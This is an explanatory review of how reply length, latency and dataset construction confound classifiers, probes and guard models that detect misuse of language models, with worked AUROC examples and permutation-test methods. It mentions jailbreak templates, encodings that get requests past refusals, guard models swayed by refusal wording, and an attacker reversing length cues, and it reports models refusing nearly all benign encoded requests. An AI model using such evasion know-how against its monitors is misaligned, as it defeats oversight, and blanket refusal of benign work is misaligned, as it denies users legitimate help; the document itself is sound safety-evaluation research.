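# Separating content from length and latency when classifying misuse of language models

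## How length and latency can give away a label

Companies that run language models forbid certain uses, such as getting help with a weapon or malware. To enforce these rules across millions of conversations, they use classifiers, which are programs that take in a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation and return a score for how likely it is to involve misuse. Researchers test a classifier on examples labelled harmful or harmless, and usually treat a good test result as evidence that the classifier responds to harmful content.

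A misuse classifier sometimes responds to something other than content. If the harmful examples in the dataset are shorter or longer than the harmless ones, a program that only counts words will separate the two groups. So will a program that only measures response time, because a language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and longer replies take longer to write. A property that differs between the labelled groups and can produce the classifier's score by itself is called a confound. Length is a common confound in misuse data, partly because models answer harmful and harmless requests differently and partly because dataset builders often take the two groups from different sources.

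### Three labels that studies mix up

A harmful request is a prompt that asks for something the provider's policy forbids, regardless of how the model replies. A refusal is a reply that declines the request, and compliance is a reply that does what the user asked. A harmful response is a reply that supplies forbidden content. All three distinctions are often labeled "harmful" or "unsafe", but a classifier that does well on one can do badly on another.

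*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a moderation tool that judges harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals separately. It illustrates the reason with the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A model that misunderstands and refuses has written harmless text, and so has one that explains how to do it, so a label for harmful responses does not distinguish the mistaken refusal from the correct answer. Three annotators labelled 1,725 pairs of prompt and reply. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement), was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. Refusal is the easiest of the three to recognise, which makes it a tempting substitute for the other two.

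A prompt's harmfulness is a poor stand-in for the harmfulness of the reply. For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) sent each of 1,250 prompts written by trained annotators to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filtering switched off. Annotators then rated the severity of each prompt and reply independently. Of the 854 harmful prompts, 763 (89.3%) drew a reply less severe than the prompt, and only 12.8% drew a harmful reply. Using the prompt label to flag harmful replies would also have missed 32 of the 141, which followed harmless prompts. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every severity level, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic, but they are reason enough not to substitute one label for the other.

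The line between refusing and answering is not always clear. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) sorts replies into five types: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance gives general information that the user could not act on and contains no refusal wording, but the study counts it as a kind of refusal. A detector that searches for phrases like "I can't" would count it as an answer, and the definition doesn't require it to be short.

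### How researchers score a detector

The usual metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) states the convention that a tie counts as one half. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the detector ranks examples backwards. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show what produced that order.

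Two kinds of detector are common in this field. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. A guard model is a separate model that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe.

Length and latency can both reflect refusal when the researcher wants to measure harm. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found only weak similarity between the activation patterns that mark a harmful request and those linked to refusing it. A probe meant to detect harm but trained on refusal labels may therefore learn the refusal pattern instead. Guard models can also be misled by refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that refusal wording in a reply pushes many of them towards a verdict of "safe", and that smaller ones are generally more vulnerable.

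### From a harmful request to a short, quick reply

Harm is most commonly linked to response length and latency through refusals. Models are more likely to refuse harmful requests, refusals are usually short, and short replies finish sooner.

Current models refuse harmful prompts far more often than benign ones. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent the prompts of JailbreakBench, a public test set with a harmful part and a benign part, to six commercial models in August 2026. The models refused between 70.1% and 95.9% of the harmful prompts and between 3.0% and 10.0% of the benign ones. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts that models had wrongly refused with the full datasets they came from, in several languages, and found that their lengths largely overlapped. Prompt length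 therefore does not seem to trigger refusals, so when refusal makes length a clue to the label, the clue is the length of the reply.

The median reply in the data of Hu and colleagues has 1,004 characters, while a stock refusal has only 48: "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." Some researchers include length in the definition of a refusal. For example, *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or has fewer than 50 characters. Any detector tested against that label would therefore get some credit for tracking length.

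Not every refusal is short. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared the refusals of 16 models and found that GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models mostly decline and stop there, while Gemini 2.5 Pro carries out some alternative task in 67% of its refusals. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured refusals in tokens and found significant differences between models and between the demographic groups that the prompts concerned. A length rule tuned on one model's refusals may well fail on another's.

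The third link follows from how a model produces text. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, describe two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one after another, each depending on everything before it. The time to first token is the delay between sending the request and receiving that first piece, and consists mostly of queueing and prefill. The inter-token latency is the gap between one token and the next. For a reply of N tokens:

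total time = time to first token + (gap before token 2 + gap before token 3 + … + gap before token N)

If the gaps between tokens are roughly equal, the total response time increases linearly with the number of tokens. Suppose the first token takes half a second and each later one takes 20 milliseconds. A 12-token refusal then finishes in 0.72 seconds, and a 221-token answer, the median length in the corpus of Hu and colleagues, finishes in 4.9 seconds.

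In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) tested whether total response time rises linearly with token count. For models running on their own machine, the correlation between the two was at least 0.987. For GPT-4o, which they reached over the internet, it was 0.370. They suspected that other customers' requests, network congestion and the provider's speed-up techniques weakened the correlation. Most of the variation seemed to come from the server, since network delay varied by about 30%, while the time per token could more than double.

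Noise on that scale weakens the signal but doesn't necessarily remove it. In the invented case, the refusal would take 0.94 seconds if its gaps doubled and the long answer would take 2.7 seconds if its gaps halved, so the refusal would still finish well before the answer. It is hard to separate two replies of similar length by timing, but a one-line refusal and a page of text differ enough in length that a timing-only baseline (a classifier given only when and for how long the system responded) is worth running.

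Some delays have nothing to do with the length of the reply. Servers often keep the results of prefill and reuse them when a new prompt opens with the same text as an earlier one, so the first token arrives sooner. Providers also put filters in front of the model, and when a filter stops a request before the model starts writing, there is no decode stage to time. In the full set of 7,664 prompts that Jordan tried on Anthropic's Opus 5, an input classifier stopped 794 requests and the model refused 790, so about half of what a user would see as refusals came from the filter.

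### A worked example

In a hypothetical dataset of 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, the model refuses 90 of the harmful ones and 5 of the benign ones. Every refusal is short and every answer is long.

| | Refused (short reply) | Answered (long reply) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 |
| Benign requests | 5 | 95 |

Now apply the rule "short means harmful". It flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests, a true positive rate of 0.90, and 5 of the 100 benign ones, a false positive rate of 0.05. For the AUROC, pair every harmful request with every benign one, which makes 10,000 pairs. In 90 × 95 = 8,550 of them the harmful request got the short reply and the benign one the long reply, so the rule ranks them correctly. In 1,400 pairs both replies have the same length, and each counts one half. In the last 50 the rule has the order backwards. The AUROC is (8,550 + 700) / 10,000 = 0.925.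 For any yes-or-no rule there is a quicker way to the same number:

AUROC = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.90 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.925

The rule misses all 10 harmful requests that the model answered, which are the ones a provider most needs to find, even though its score would look respectable in a results table. The model had already refused the 90 it catches. The rule would score similarly at the real refusal rates that Jordan measured on JailbreakBench, from 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol to 0.93 for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, again assuming that refusals are always short and answers always long.

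The result changes if the label is harmful response. Suppose the 10 harmful requests that the model answered all got the forbidden content, and the other 190 replies are clean. All 10 positives are now long, while 95 of the negatives are short and 95 are long. The rule "short means harmful" catches none of the positives and flags half of the negatives, so its AUROC is (1 + 0 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25.

| Label | Positive examples | AUROC of "short means positive" | AUROC of "long means positive" |
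|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 95 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Harmful request | 100 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| Harmful response | 10 | 0.250 | 0.750 |

The replies are the same in every row. If the test set contained only the 100 harmful requests, the rule "long means harmful response" would score a perfect 1 without using any of the words.

This kind of reversal can also happen without any effect of length, when a detector is tested on one label and deployed for another. Luo and colleagues scored prompts from a model's internal attention patterns. The score separated harmful from benign requests with an AUROC of 0.936, which fell to 0.803 when they wrapped both kinds in jailbreak templates, text meant to get a request past a model's refusals. Of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, 27 drew a harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B. The same score had an AUROC of 0.220 for picking out those 27, so it tended to rank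 successful attacks below failed ones. Length does not explain this, since a classifier given only length reached no more than 0.49 to 0.62 in their controls.

The evidence on length is mixed for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that harmful answers came with longer reasoning. *D-REX* (2025) found the same pattern across models, as more attacks succeeded against those that reasoned longer. But when it split each model's attempts into five groups by reasoning length, it found no consistent trend.

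### Other ways length gets into the data

The link that refusals create between a response's length or latency and its label comes from the model's behavior, so it will hold in live traffic as long as the model keeps refusing briefly. Other links come from how a dataset was built or scored and may not exist elsewhere. The two kinds of link therefore need different statistical adjustments.

The clearest case is when the examples for each label come from different collections. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses a common method to find the pattern of activations behind refusal. It averages the activations for 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench and for 450 harmless prompts from Alpaca, then subtracts one average from the other. The result can reflect any difference between the two collections, such as phrasing, topic or length, as well as harmfulness. Luo and colleagues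 cite earlier work in which testing safety detectors on the sources they were trained on overstated their AUROC by 0.080 to 0.165.

Jailbreak templates make prompts longer. The plain prompts of Hu and colleagues have a median of 21 tokens, and a role-play story wrapped around one can easily be several times as long. If a researcher wraps only the harmful prompts, a token count is enough to identify them. Luo and colleagues avoided this by applying each transformation to both harmful and harmless prompts, so length was of little use to their classifier even where encoding had made the prompts five times longer.

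In multi-turn conversations, stopping at the first successful attack makes successes and failures differ in length. Token caps also distort length. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests language models as simulators, 86 replies used all 65,536 allowed tokens without producing a usable response. Every reply that hits a cap has the same recorded length, regardless of how it would have continued. A tight cap would also narrow the difference in length between refusals and answers by cutting the answers short.

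Many studies use another model to grade how harmful a reply is, and those grades can also depend on length. In *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (2025), longer replies tended to get higher harm grades (a correlation of 0.338). The grading rubric may favour elaborate answers, as the paper suggests, but refusals alone would produce some correlation of this kind because they are short and get low grades.

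### Partial-input baselines

Researchers can test for this kind of leak with a partial-input baseline. They remove the part of the input that a system would need to do the task properly, then train a classifier on what is left. If the classifier still succeeds, the dataset leaks the label.

The best-known case comes from natural language inference. In this task, a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this. In 2018, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*). On SNLI, the Stanford dataset, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most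 frequent label.

The way crowd workers wrote the data made the labels easier to guess. They saw a picture caption and had to write one entailment, one neutral sentence and one contradiction. For contradictions they used words like "nobody" and "no". For entailments they seem often to have just deleted words from the caption, which made those sentences short, while neutral sentences needed an added detail and came out longer. Half of the sentences with 12 or more tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments, so length alone partly predicted the label.

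Two other papers from the same spring reported similar results. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, used a different statistical method to show that the hypotheses in SNLI predict the labels. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested hypothesis-only classifiers on ten datasets. The classifiers beat always guessing the most frequent label on six of them, and scored 69.0% on SNLI. The leak also inflated the scores of models that read both the premise and the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones.

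A length-only baseline, which is a classifier given only a count of characters, tokens or turns, is also a partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows that such a baseline can prove a dataset has shortcuts by succeeding, but its failure does not rule them out. The paper uses a modified version of SNLI in which each example appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is replaced by the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance on this data, even though the premise states the answer.

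The same thing could happen with lengths. Suppose every harmful example pairs a short prompt with a long reply or a long prompt with a short reply, in equal numbers, while every harmless example has both short or both long, also in equal numbers. Neither length alone would help predict the label, but together they would identify every one. A near-chance result from one length therefore rules out only a leak through that length alone. The same caution applies to later work on natural language inference, such as *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020), where hypothesis-only models fell to chance on ANLI, an adversarially built dataset. Researchers still use the hypothesis-only baseline despite this limit, for instance in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

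A leak in the dataset doesn't show that a particular detector exploits it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested for the leak and its exploitation separately, in models that read the log of an AI agent's work and name the step where it went wrong. In one set of 311 logs, the benchmark's makers had planted an error in each run, and as a side effect the agent's written reasoning stopped right after it. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning said, was 99.7% accurate, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a similar leak in other benchmarks, where the labelled step is usually where the agent gave up and a rule that picks the last step is almost always right.

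Xu and Gao then moved the clue by filling the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, leaving the error where it was. Judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, which had scored close to 100%, lost between 31 and 99 points. Judges without that training lost at most 9. The clue to the label had been available to every judge, but only the fine-tuned ones had learned to depend on it. The equivalent experiment for a misuse detector is to lengthen or shorten the text without changing its content and check whether the score changes.

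## Prompt length in matched harmful and benign requests

Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same theme can stop a classifier from relying on topic. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) does this in the test set that Jordan used, which has 100 harmful requests and 100 benign counterparts. One harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its counterpart asks for a description of businesses that have misused charitable donations. A detector that reacts to any mention of charity would flag both.

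In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that harmful requests were longer on average than benign requests matched by theme, at 86.0 characters versus 73.8. Character count alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.654. The average difference is only about two words, and it does not appear in every pair. In the charity pair, the benign request is longer, with 83 characters to the harmful one's 82.

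The pairing in this test set may well reduce confounding from length compared with two unrelated collections, but the remaining length difference is enough to mislead a significance test. Researchers sometimes choose the set because they believe it controls for length. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), which traces how refusals arise inside a model, cites reduced confounding from sentence length as one reason for using it.

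### Refusing harmful and benign requests alike

Zhang's group used the 200 requests in two studies in September 2026. *Unread or Unenforced?* covers guard models, and a companion study covers refusals by four open chat models. In both, the group also sent each request in encodings, which change the text's surface but not the request itself. Longer requests stay longer when encoded, so the length difference between harmful and benign requests remains.

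The companion study measured the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for benign requests. The gap is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses everything. The results below are for plain text and the one encoding that passed the group's checks on all four models.

| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Harmful refused, encoded | Benign refused, plain | Benign refused, encoded | Gap, plain | Gap, encoded |
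|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The four models look almost equally safe on encoded harmful requests, with refusal rates between 0.91 and 0.99. But Llama also refuses practically all benign requests in this format, while Qwen still mostly distinguishes them from harmful ones, a difference that a benchmark with only harmful requests would not detect.

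Prompt length could also explain the remaining gaps. The harmful requests are longer, so a model that refused longer requests more often, regardless of their content, would also show a gap.

### Why an ordinary permutation test does not help

A permutation test estimates how high a detector's AUROC could be by chance. The researcher shuffles the "harmful" and "benign" labels among all the requests, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats this many times. If the real AUROC is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the detector's scores are probably related to the labels.

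Shuffling the labels breaks every link between them and the requests, including the link through length. A low p-value (the share of shuffles that do at least as well as the real labels) therefore shows that something separates the groups, but not whether it is length or something else.

A program that only counts characters would pass this test. With m harmful and n benign examples, shuffled labels give an average AUROC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about

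√((m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n)) = √(201 / 120,000) ≈ 0.041

The 0.654 from character count is nearly four standard deviations above chance.

In the companion study, the group trained a probe to separate plain harmful requests from plain benign ones, then applied it to the encoded versions. The probe passed an ordinary permutation test on 14 of 15 encodings, but passed on only two when it also had to beat its usual scores on encodings the model could not read at all.

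In the guard study, much of this kind of success disappeared once the test accounted for length. Zhang and colleagues trained similar probes on the activations of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard and tested them on 19 encodings. The probes passed the ordinary test on 17 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. When the null preserved the link between length and label, they passed on 6 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard.

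The encodings that no longer passed after adjusting for length were mostly ones where the probe had no content to detect. The researchers asked the general-purpose model underlying each guard to write out the encoded text. At least 10 of Llama Guard's 17 passes and 7 of WildGuard's 12 were on encodings that the underlying model never decoded. Adjusting for length cut these to 1 and 3. The few that remained presumably reflect some other difference between the two sets of requests.

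### The length-stratified permutation test

The null that Zhang and colleagues used comes from a length-stratified permutation test, which shuffles labels only among requests of similar length. For a probe, it works like this:

1. Score every encoded request with the probe and compute the AUROC with the true labels.
2. Sort the requests into bins by their length in characters. The group used ten bins, which would hold 20 requests each if they were equal in size.
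3. Shuffle the labels inside each bin and leave the scores alone. A bin of long requests with 13 harmful and 7 benign labels still has 13 and 7 afterwards, on different requests.
4. Recompute the AUROC with the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, in this case 200 times.
6. Compute the p-value: p = (1 + number of shuffles that reached the real AUROC) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The added ones count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. Without them, a p-value could be zero, which *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out is impossible when every arrangement is tried. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, which means only that no shuffle reached the real score.

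The group read activations from 64 places in each guard (32 layers at two positions in the text) and reported the best result. Choosing the best of 64 would inflate the result, so the group also took the best of 64 for each shuffle.

In an invented set of 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, the longer half contains 65 harmful and 35 benign requests, and the shorter half contains 35 harmful and 65 benign. One detector flags every request in the longer half. Another flags 80% of the harmful requests and 20% of the benign ones in each half.

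| Detector | Real AUROC | Labels shuffled freely | Labels shuffled within length bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every long request | 0.65 | about 0.50 | exactly 0.65 |
| Flags 80% of harmful, 20% of benign | 0.80 | about 0.50 | about 0.53 |

Fewer than one in 10,000 random shuffles of the labels across all requests would match the length detector's score of 0.65, so the detector passes the ordinary test. Shuffling only within length bins always leaves 65 harmful labels in the long half and gives the same 0.65, so the detector's p-value on that test is 1. The second detector passes both tests because its score of 0.80 is far above what either kind of shuffle produces.

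The test shows whether a detector picks up on something beyond length, but the average in the last column is not a reliable estimate of how much length contributed to the AUROC. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, proposed this kind of estimate for medical classifiers, but *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) found that it can be biased.

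The significance test also depends on which labels are shuffled. Chaibub Neto shuffles the training labels as well and retrains the classifier each time. Zhang and colleagues kept the trained probe fixed, because probes trained on shuffled labels gave AUROCs clustered so tightly around 0.5 that almost any real result would have looked significant.

The bins must be narrow enough that length hardly matters inside them. If a bin runs from 60 to 120 characters, its harmful requests may still be longer than its benign ones, and a detector that uses only length can score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. But very narrow bins leave few labels to exchange, and a bin whose requests all have the same label contributes nothing to the test. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) analyses this trade-off. When examples rarely share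 the same value of the confound, no test can both control false alarms and detect real effects without some assumption, such as that the data change smoothly as the confound changes.

Under such an assumption, very small bins can work. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) showed that even pairing each example with its nearest neighbour loses only limited power. A practical safeguard is to vary the number of bins, as Zhang and colleagues did with 5, 10 and 20. Three of the seven encodings that passed for WildGuard at ten bins did not have stable results across these bin counts.

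### Subtracting an AUROC from a refusal rate

The group initially handled length differently in the companion study, and made a mistake. Its software took a probe's AUROC and subtracted 0.654, the AUROC from length alone. It then subtracted the same number from results that were rates, including the refusal gap.

The subtraction makes no sense for a refusal gap, because no separation means an AUROC of 0.5 but a refusal gap of 0. Qwen's encoded gap of 0.61 becomes −0.04 after the subtraction, as if the model separated the requests less well than their lengths do. For this reason, the software withheld every rate-based result in every run, without testing any of them against the data.

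Converting Qwen's gap to an AUROC reverses the verdict for Qwen. Refusal is a yes-or-no rule, so a gap of 0.61 corresponds to an AUROC of (1 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.805, well above the 0.654 for length alone. But models still shouldn't be required to beat the length-only AUROC, because a model could fall below it without being influenced by length at all. Mistral's gap of 0.28, for example, corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64, which a model could reach that way.

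A null must be on the same scale as the statistic it tests, so the null for a refusal gap comes from shuffling the harmful and benign labels within length bins and recomputing the gap after each shuffle. The observed gap exceeded this null by 0.13 to 0.43 on three models. Llama had no refusal gap for length to explain.

### How much of the refusal gap was due to length

The group also compared harmful and benign refusal rates among requests of similar length. Matching by length changed the gap between the two rates by +0.002, +0.003, −0.014 and −0.024 on the four models. The largest change is less than a tenth of the smallest non-zero gap, Mistral's 0.28. Running the same requests again moved the gaps by 0.01 to 0.06. Harmful and benign prompts do differ in length, but this explains almost none of the difference in refusals. This fits the earlier finding that wrongly refused prompts are about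 as long as other prompts.

Counting tokens instead of characters makes little difference. The encoding in the table roughly quadruples the number of tokens per character, but it does so almost evenly across requests, so their order from shortest to longest barely changes (a rank correlation of 0.98). The length-only AUROC falls from 0.654 to between 0.647 and 0.651, and the length-matched gap changes by at most 0.02.

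Whether length was measured in characters or tokens mattered more in the guard study. Zhang and colleagues calculated the largest gap that a length rule could produce by blocking either the longest or the shortest requests, if it blocked as many as the real guard did. Across six combinations of guard and encoding, the guards' gaps ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The length rule's gaps ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, taking the larger of the character and token results. The guard's gap was larger in all six combinations, by 0.10 to 0.32.

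The narrowest of those margins came from WildGuard. Switching from characters to tokens raised the length-only AUROC slightly, from 0.654 to 0.663, but raised the largest gap that the length rule could produce from 0.22 to 0.34. This is another reason not to use a length AUROC as the control for a block rate, since the AUROC summarises the whole ordering while the rate depends on how the lengths fall around one cut-off.

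The refusal results are based on 100 requests per cell, and the group treats differences below about 0.15 as too small to resolve. All four chat models are open and have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may respond to length differently. The group also tuned its thresholds and chose its encodings on the same 200 requests it reports on.

Another model, GPT-5 mini, decided which replies were refusals, and it was instructed to count a reply that merely repeated the request as a refusal. Leaving out such replies changed Llama's encoded gap by only 0.002. All of these checks concern the length of the request, not the length of the reply, which is a separate confound.

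### Why the group withdrew its probe result

The companion study originally reported a second finding, that the probe trained on plain requests separated the encoded harmful requests from the encoded benign ones almost perfectly on all four models. This suggested that the models still internally represented the harm in an encoded request, even where their refusals no longer depended on it.

The group trained the probe on all 200 plain requests and tested it on encoded versions of the same requests. When a model can read an encoding, its activations for an encoded request resemble those for the plain version. The probe had already learned the plain version's label, so it could score well by recognising the request, even if it had learned nothing general about harm.

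To test this, the group trained the probe on some of the requests and scored it on encoded versions of the rest. The AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811 across the four models, lower than probes achieved on unseen plain requests. For the model with the lowest AUROC, the probe did worse than a character count.

Training on fewer requests could also have lowered the score, so the group compared seen and unseen requests using equal amounts of training data. The seen requests scored 0.19 to 0.38 higher. Most of the apparent success came from having seen the requests in training, and the group withdrew the claim. It is still unknown whether the encoding damages a model's representation of harm or the model fails to use that representation.

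The refusal finding did not have this weakness, because the group obtained it by counting the chat models' refusals, not by training a classifier on the 200 requests. Length was a plausible alternative explanation for those counts, and the length-stratified test addressed it.

That test would not have exposed the faulty probe, because a probe that has memorised the labels scores highly with the true labels and poorly with shuffled ones, even when all the requests are the same length. Testing on unseen requests catches this. When Zhang and colleagues tested the guards this way, the highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845, and one encoding that had passed every earlier check, including the one for length, failed.

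## Response length against a probe of model activations

Refusals tend to be short, so the length of a reply should help reveal whether the model complied. In 2026 Failure-First, a small project that tests language models with jailbreak prompts, reported a comparison of 798 complying replies and 953 refusals from 51 models. The complying replies averaged 1,356 tokens and the refusals 857, and token count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.651. Character count had a nearly equal AUROC on the JailbreakBench prompts (0.654), but that figure measures how well it identified harmful requests rather than compliance.

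These figures come from Failure-First's own reports. The project has one human member, Adrian Wedd, who directs AI agents that do the grading, run the statistics and write the reports.

### What the token counter detects

The counter detects compliance, and the study tested it only on replies to jailbreak prompts. It would give equally long answers to harmless and harmful questions the same score. *VerbosityGuard*, the project's draft paper on the method, proposes sending every reply of 661 tokens or more to a classifier that needs more compute. That cut-off catches 62.9% of the complying replies and 37.3% of the refusals. *VerbosityGuard* estimates that the cut-off would reduce the second classifier's workload by about 63%, but that figure is the share of refusals that fall below the cut-off. Ordinary traffic consists mostly of answers to harmless requests, so the actual reduction depends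 on how long those answers are.

Pooling 51 models also hides large differences between them. The AUROC was 0.836 for OpenAI's models and 0.784 for NVIDIA's, but 0.512 for Liquid's, 0.482 for Qwen's and 0.456 for one of two groups of Meta models. The project stresses that complying replies were longer on average for all nine providers, but a few very long replies can raise an average even when the typical complying reply is no longer than the typical refusal. In a separate analysis of 12 models, Failure-First divided the median length of complying replies by the median length of refusals. The ratio ranged from 0.52 for Devstral 24B, whose refusals were typically longer, to 30.56 for GPT-OSS 120B.

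The direction reverses in the project's full collection, where complying replies averaged 333 characters and refusals 1,006. Many of the complying replies came from models altered to stop them refusing, which wrote about 217 characters whatever the prompt. Excluding these models did not restore the expected direction, which the project attributes to similarly brief replies from compressed versions of Qwen. An attacker can also reverse the direction on purpose by demanding the answer as JSON or code, because the forbidden content may then take up less space than a refusal with an explanation.

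For 137 replies from reasoning models, the number of reasoning tokens had an AUROC of 0.503, which is close to chance, and the project withdrew an earlier claim that models reason for longer before complying. The length of the final reply did better, with an AUROC of 0.636 on the same models.

The labels may also be unreliable. For each reply, the study used a language model's verdict if there was one and a keyword rule's verdict if not. The draft paper adds that a language model checked the keyword rule's compliance verdicts. This check was necessary because the project's own audit found that only 12% of those verdicts were right. On 1,989 replies that both methods had graded, Failure-First measured a kappa of 0.126, which is little better than chance agreement. People had labelled only 76 replies, and the automated verdicts matched 84.2% of those labels.

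Length can affect the verdicts themselves. Failure-First reported that one of the two grading models returned an error on 10% to 20% of long replies, which are the ones most likely to comply. If the study lost many of these replies, it understated how well length separates the groups. Other grading errors could push the result the opposite way. If a grader's mistakes depend on length, a score that tracks length will also predict those mistakes and look more accurate than it is. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem in a study of maths and multiple-choice questions by accepting only exact matches with the right answer.

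### Predicted harm minus predicted refusal

A length baseline is most informative when compared with a detector that is supposed to pick up more than length. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for probes on four families of open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They wanted to know whether a probe can predict how a model will respond to a harmful request, as well as recognise that the request is harmful.

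Their score combines two probes. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful. The other estimates the probability that the model will refuse, and learned this from replies that a pattern-matching rule had labelled as refusals. The score is the difference:

score = predicted harmfulness − predicted refusal

With invented probabilities, the four possible cases look like this:

| | Refusal predicted | Answer predicted |
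|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |
| Harmless request | 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85 | 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 |

Only a harmful request that the model seems about to answer gets a high score. A harmful request that it will refuse scores close to a harmless one that it will answer, which makes sense if the aim is to find unsafe behaviour. But the score measures mismatch, not the probability of a harmful response.

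The study's main measure is the probe's AUROC minus the AUROC of a behavioural comparator, a method that also has access to the reply. The choice of comparator can greatly affect this difference. In a scenario that changed whether a request looked like part of a test, Li and colleagues first compared the probes with a rule that searched replies for refusal phrases. That rule scored between 0.312 and 0.487 on the four families, worse than guessing, and the probes beat it by an average of 0.392. When the comparator was a pool of three guard models, the best probes scored 0.83 for predicting behaviour and the guards scored 0.84.

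### The persona-shift scenario

In another scenario, Li and colleagues changed the conversational persona around each request. The probes' AUROC was an average of 0.204 higher than the behavioural comparator's across 12 combinations of model and random seed, with the probes ahead in 11 and tied in one. The researchers originally recorded this as a clean win for the probes, but revised the verdict after fitting a logistic regression that predicted the same label from reply length alone.

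| Model | Probe score | Response length alone | Probe minus length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.995 | −26.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.583 | 0.655 | −7.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.665 | 0.640 | +2.5 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.548 | 0.710 | −16.2 points |

Response length beat the probe on three of the four model families, and by a wide margin on Llama. The table uses the harm-minus-refusal score, while the average lead of 0.204 also includes other probe types and two base models (models without instruction training). One result can't be subtracted from the other because they don't describe exactly the same detector.

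Mistral's lead is too small to be strong evidence. The follow-up used 800 items per family, and if half of them were positive, chance alone would move an AUROC by about 0.02, nearly the size of the lead. The lead was 0.9 points in an earlier draft, before the researchers corrected the length baseline from 0.655 to 0.640.

The label in this scenario is "follow-up success". Length most likely predicts it so well because success means carrying out the request, so a refusal counts as a failure, and refusals are usually short. For Llama, where length alone reached 0.995, the label is almost equivalent to writing a long reply.

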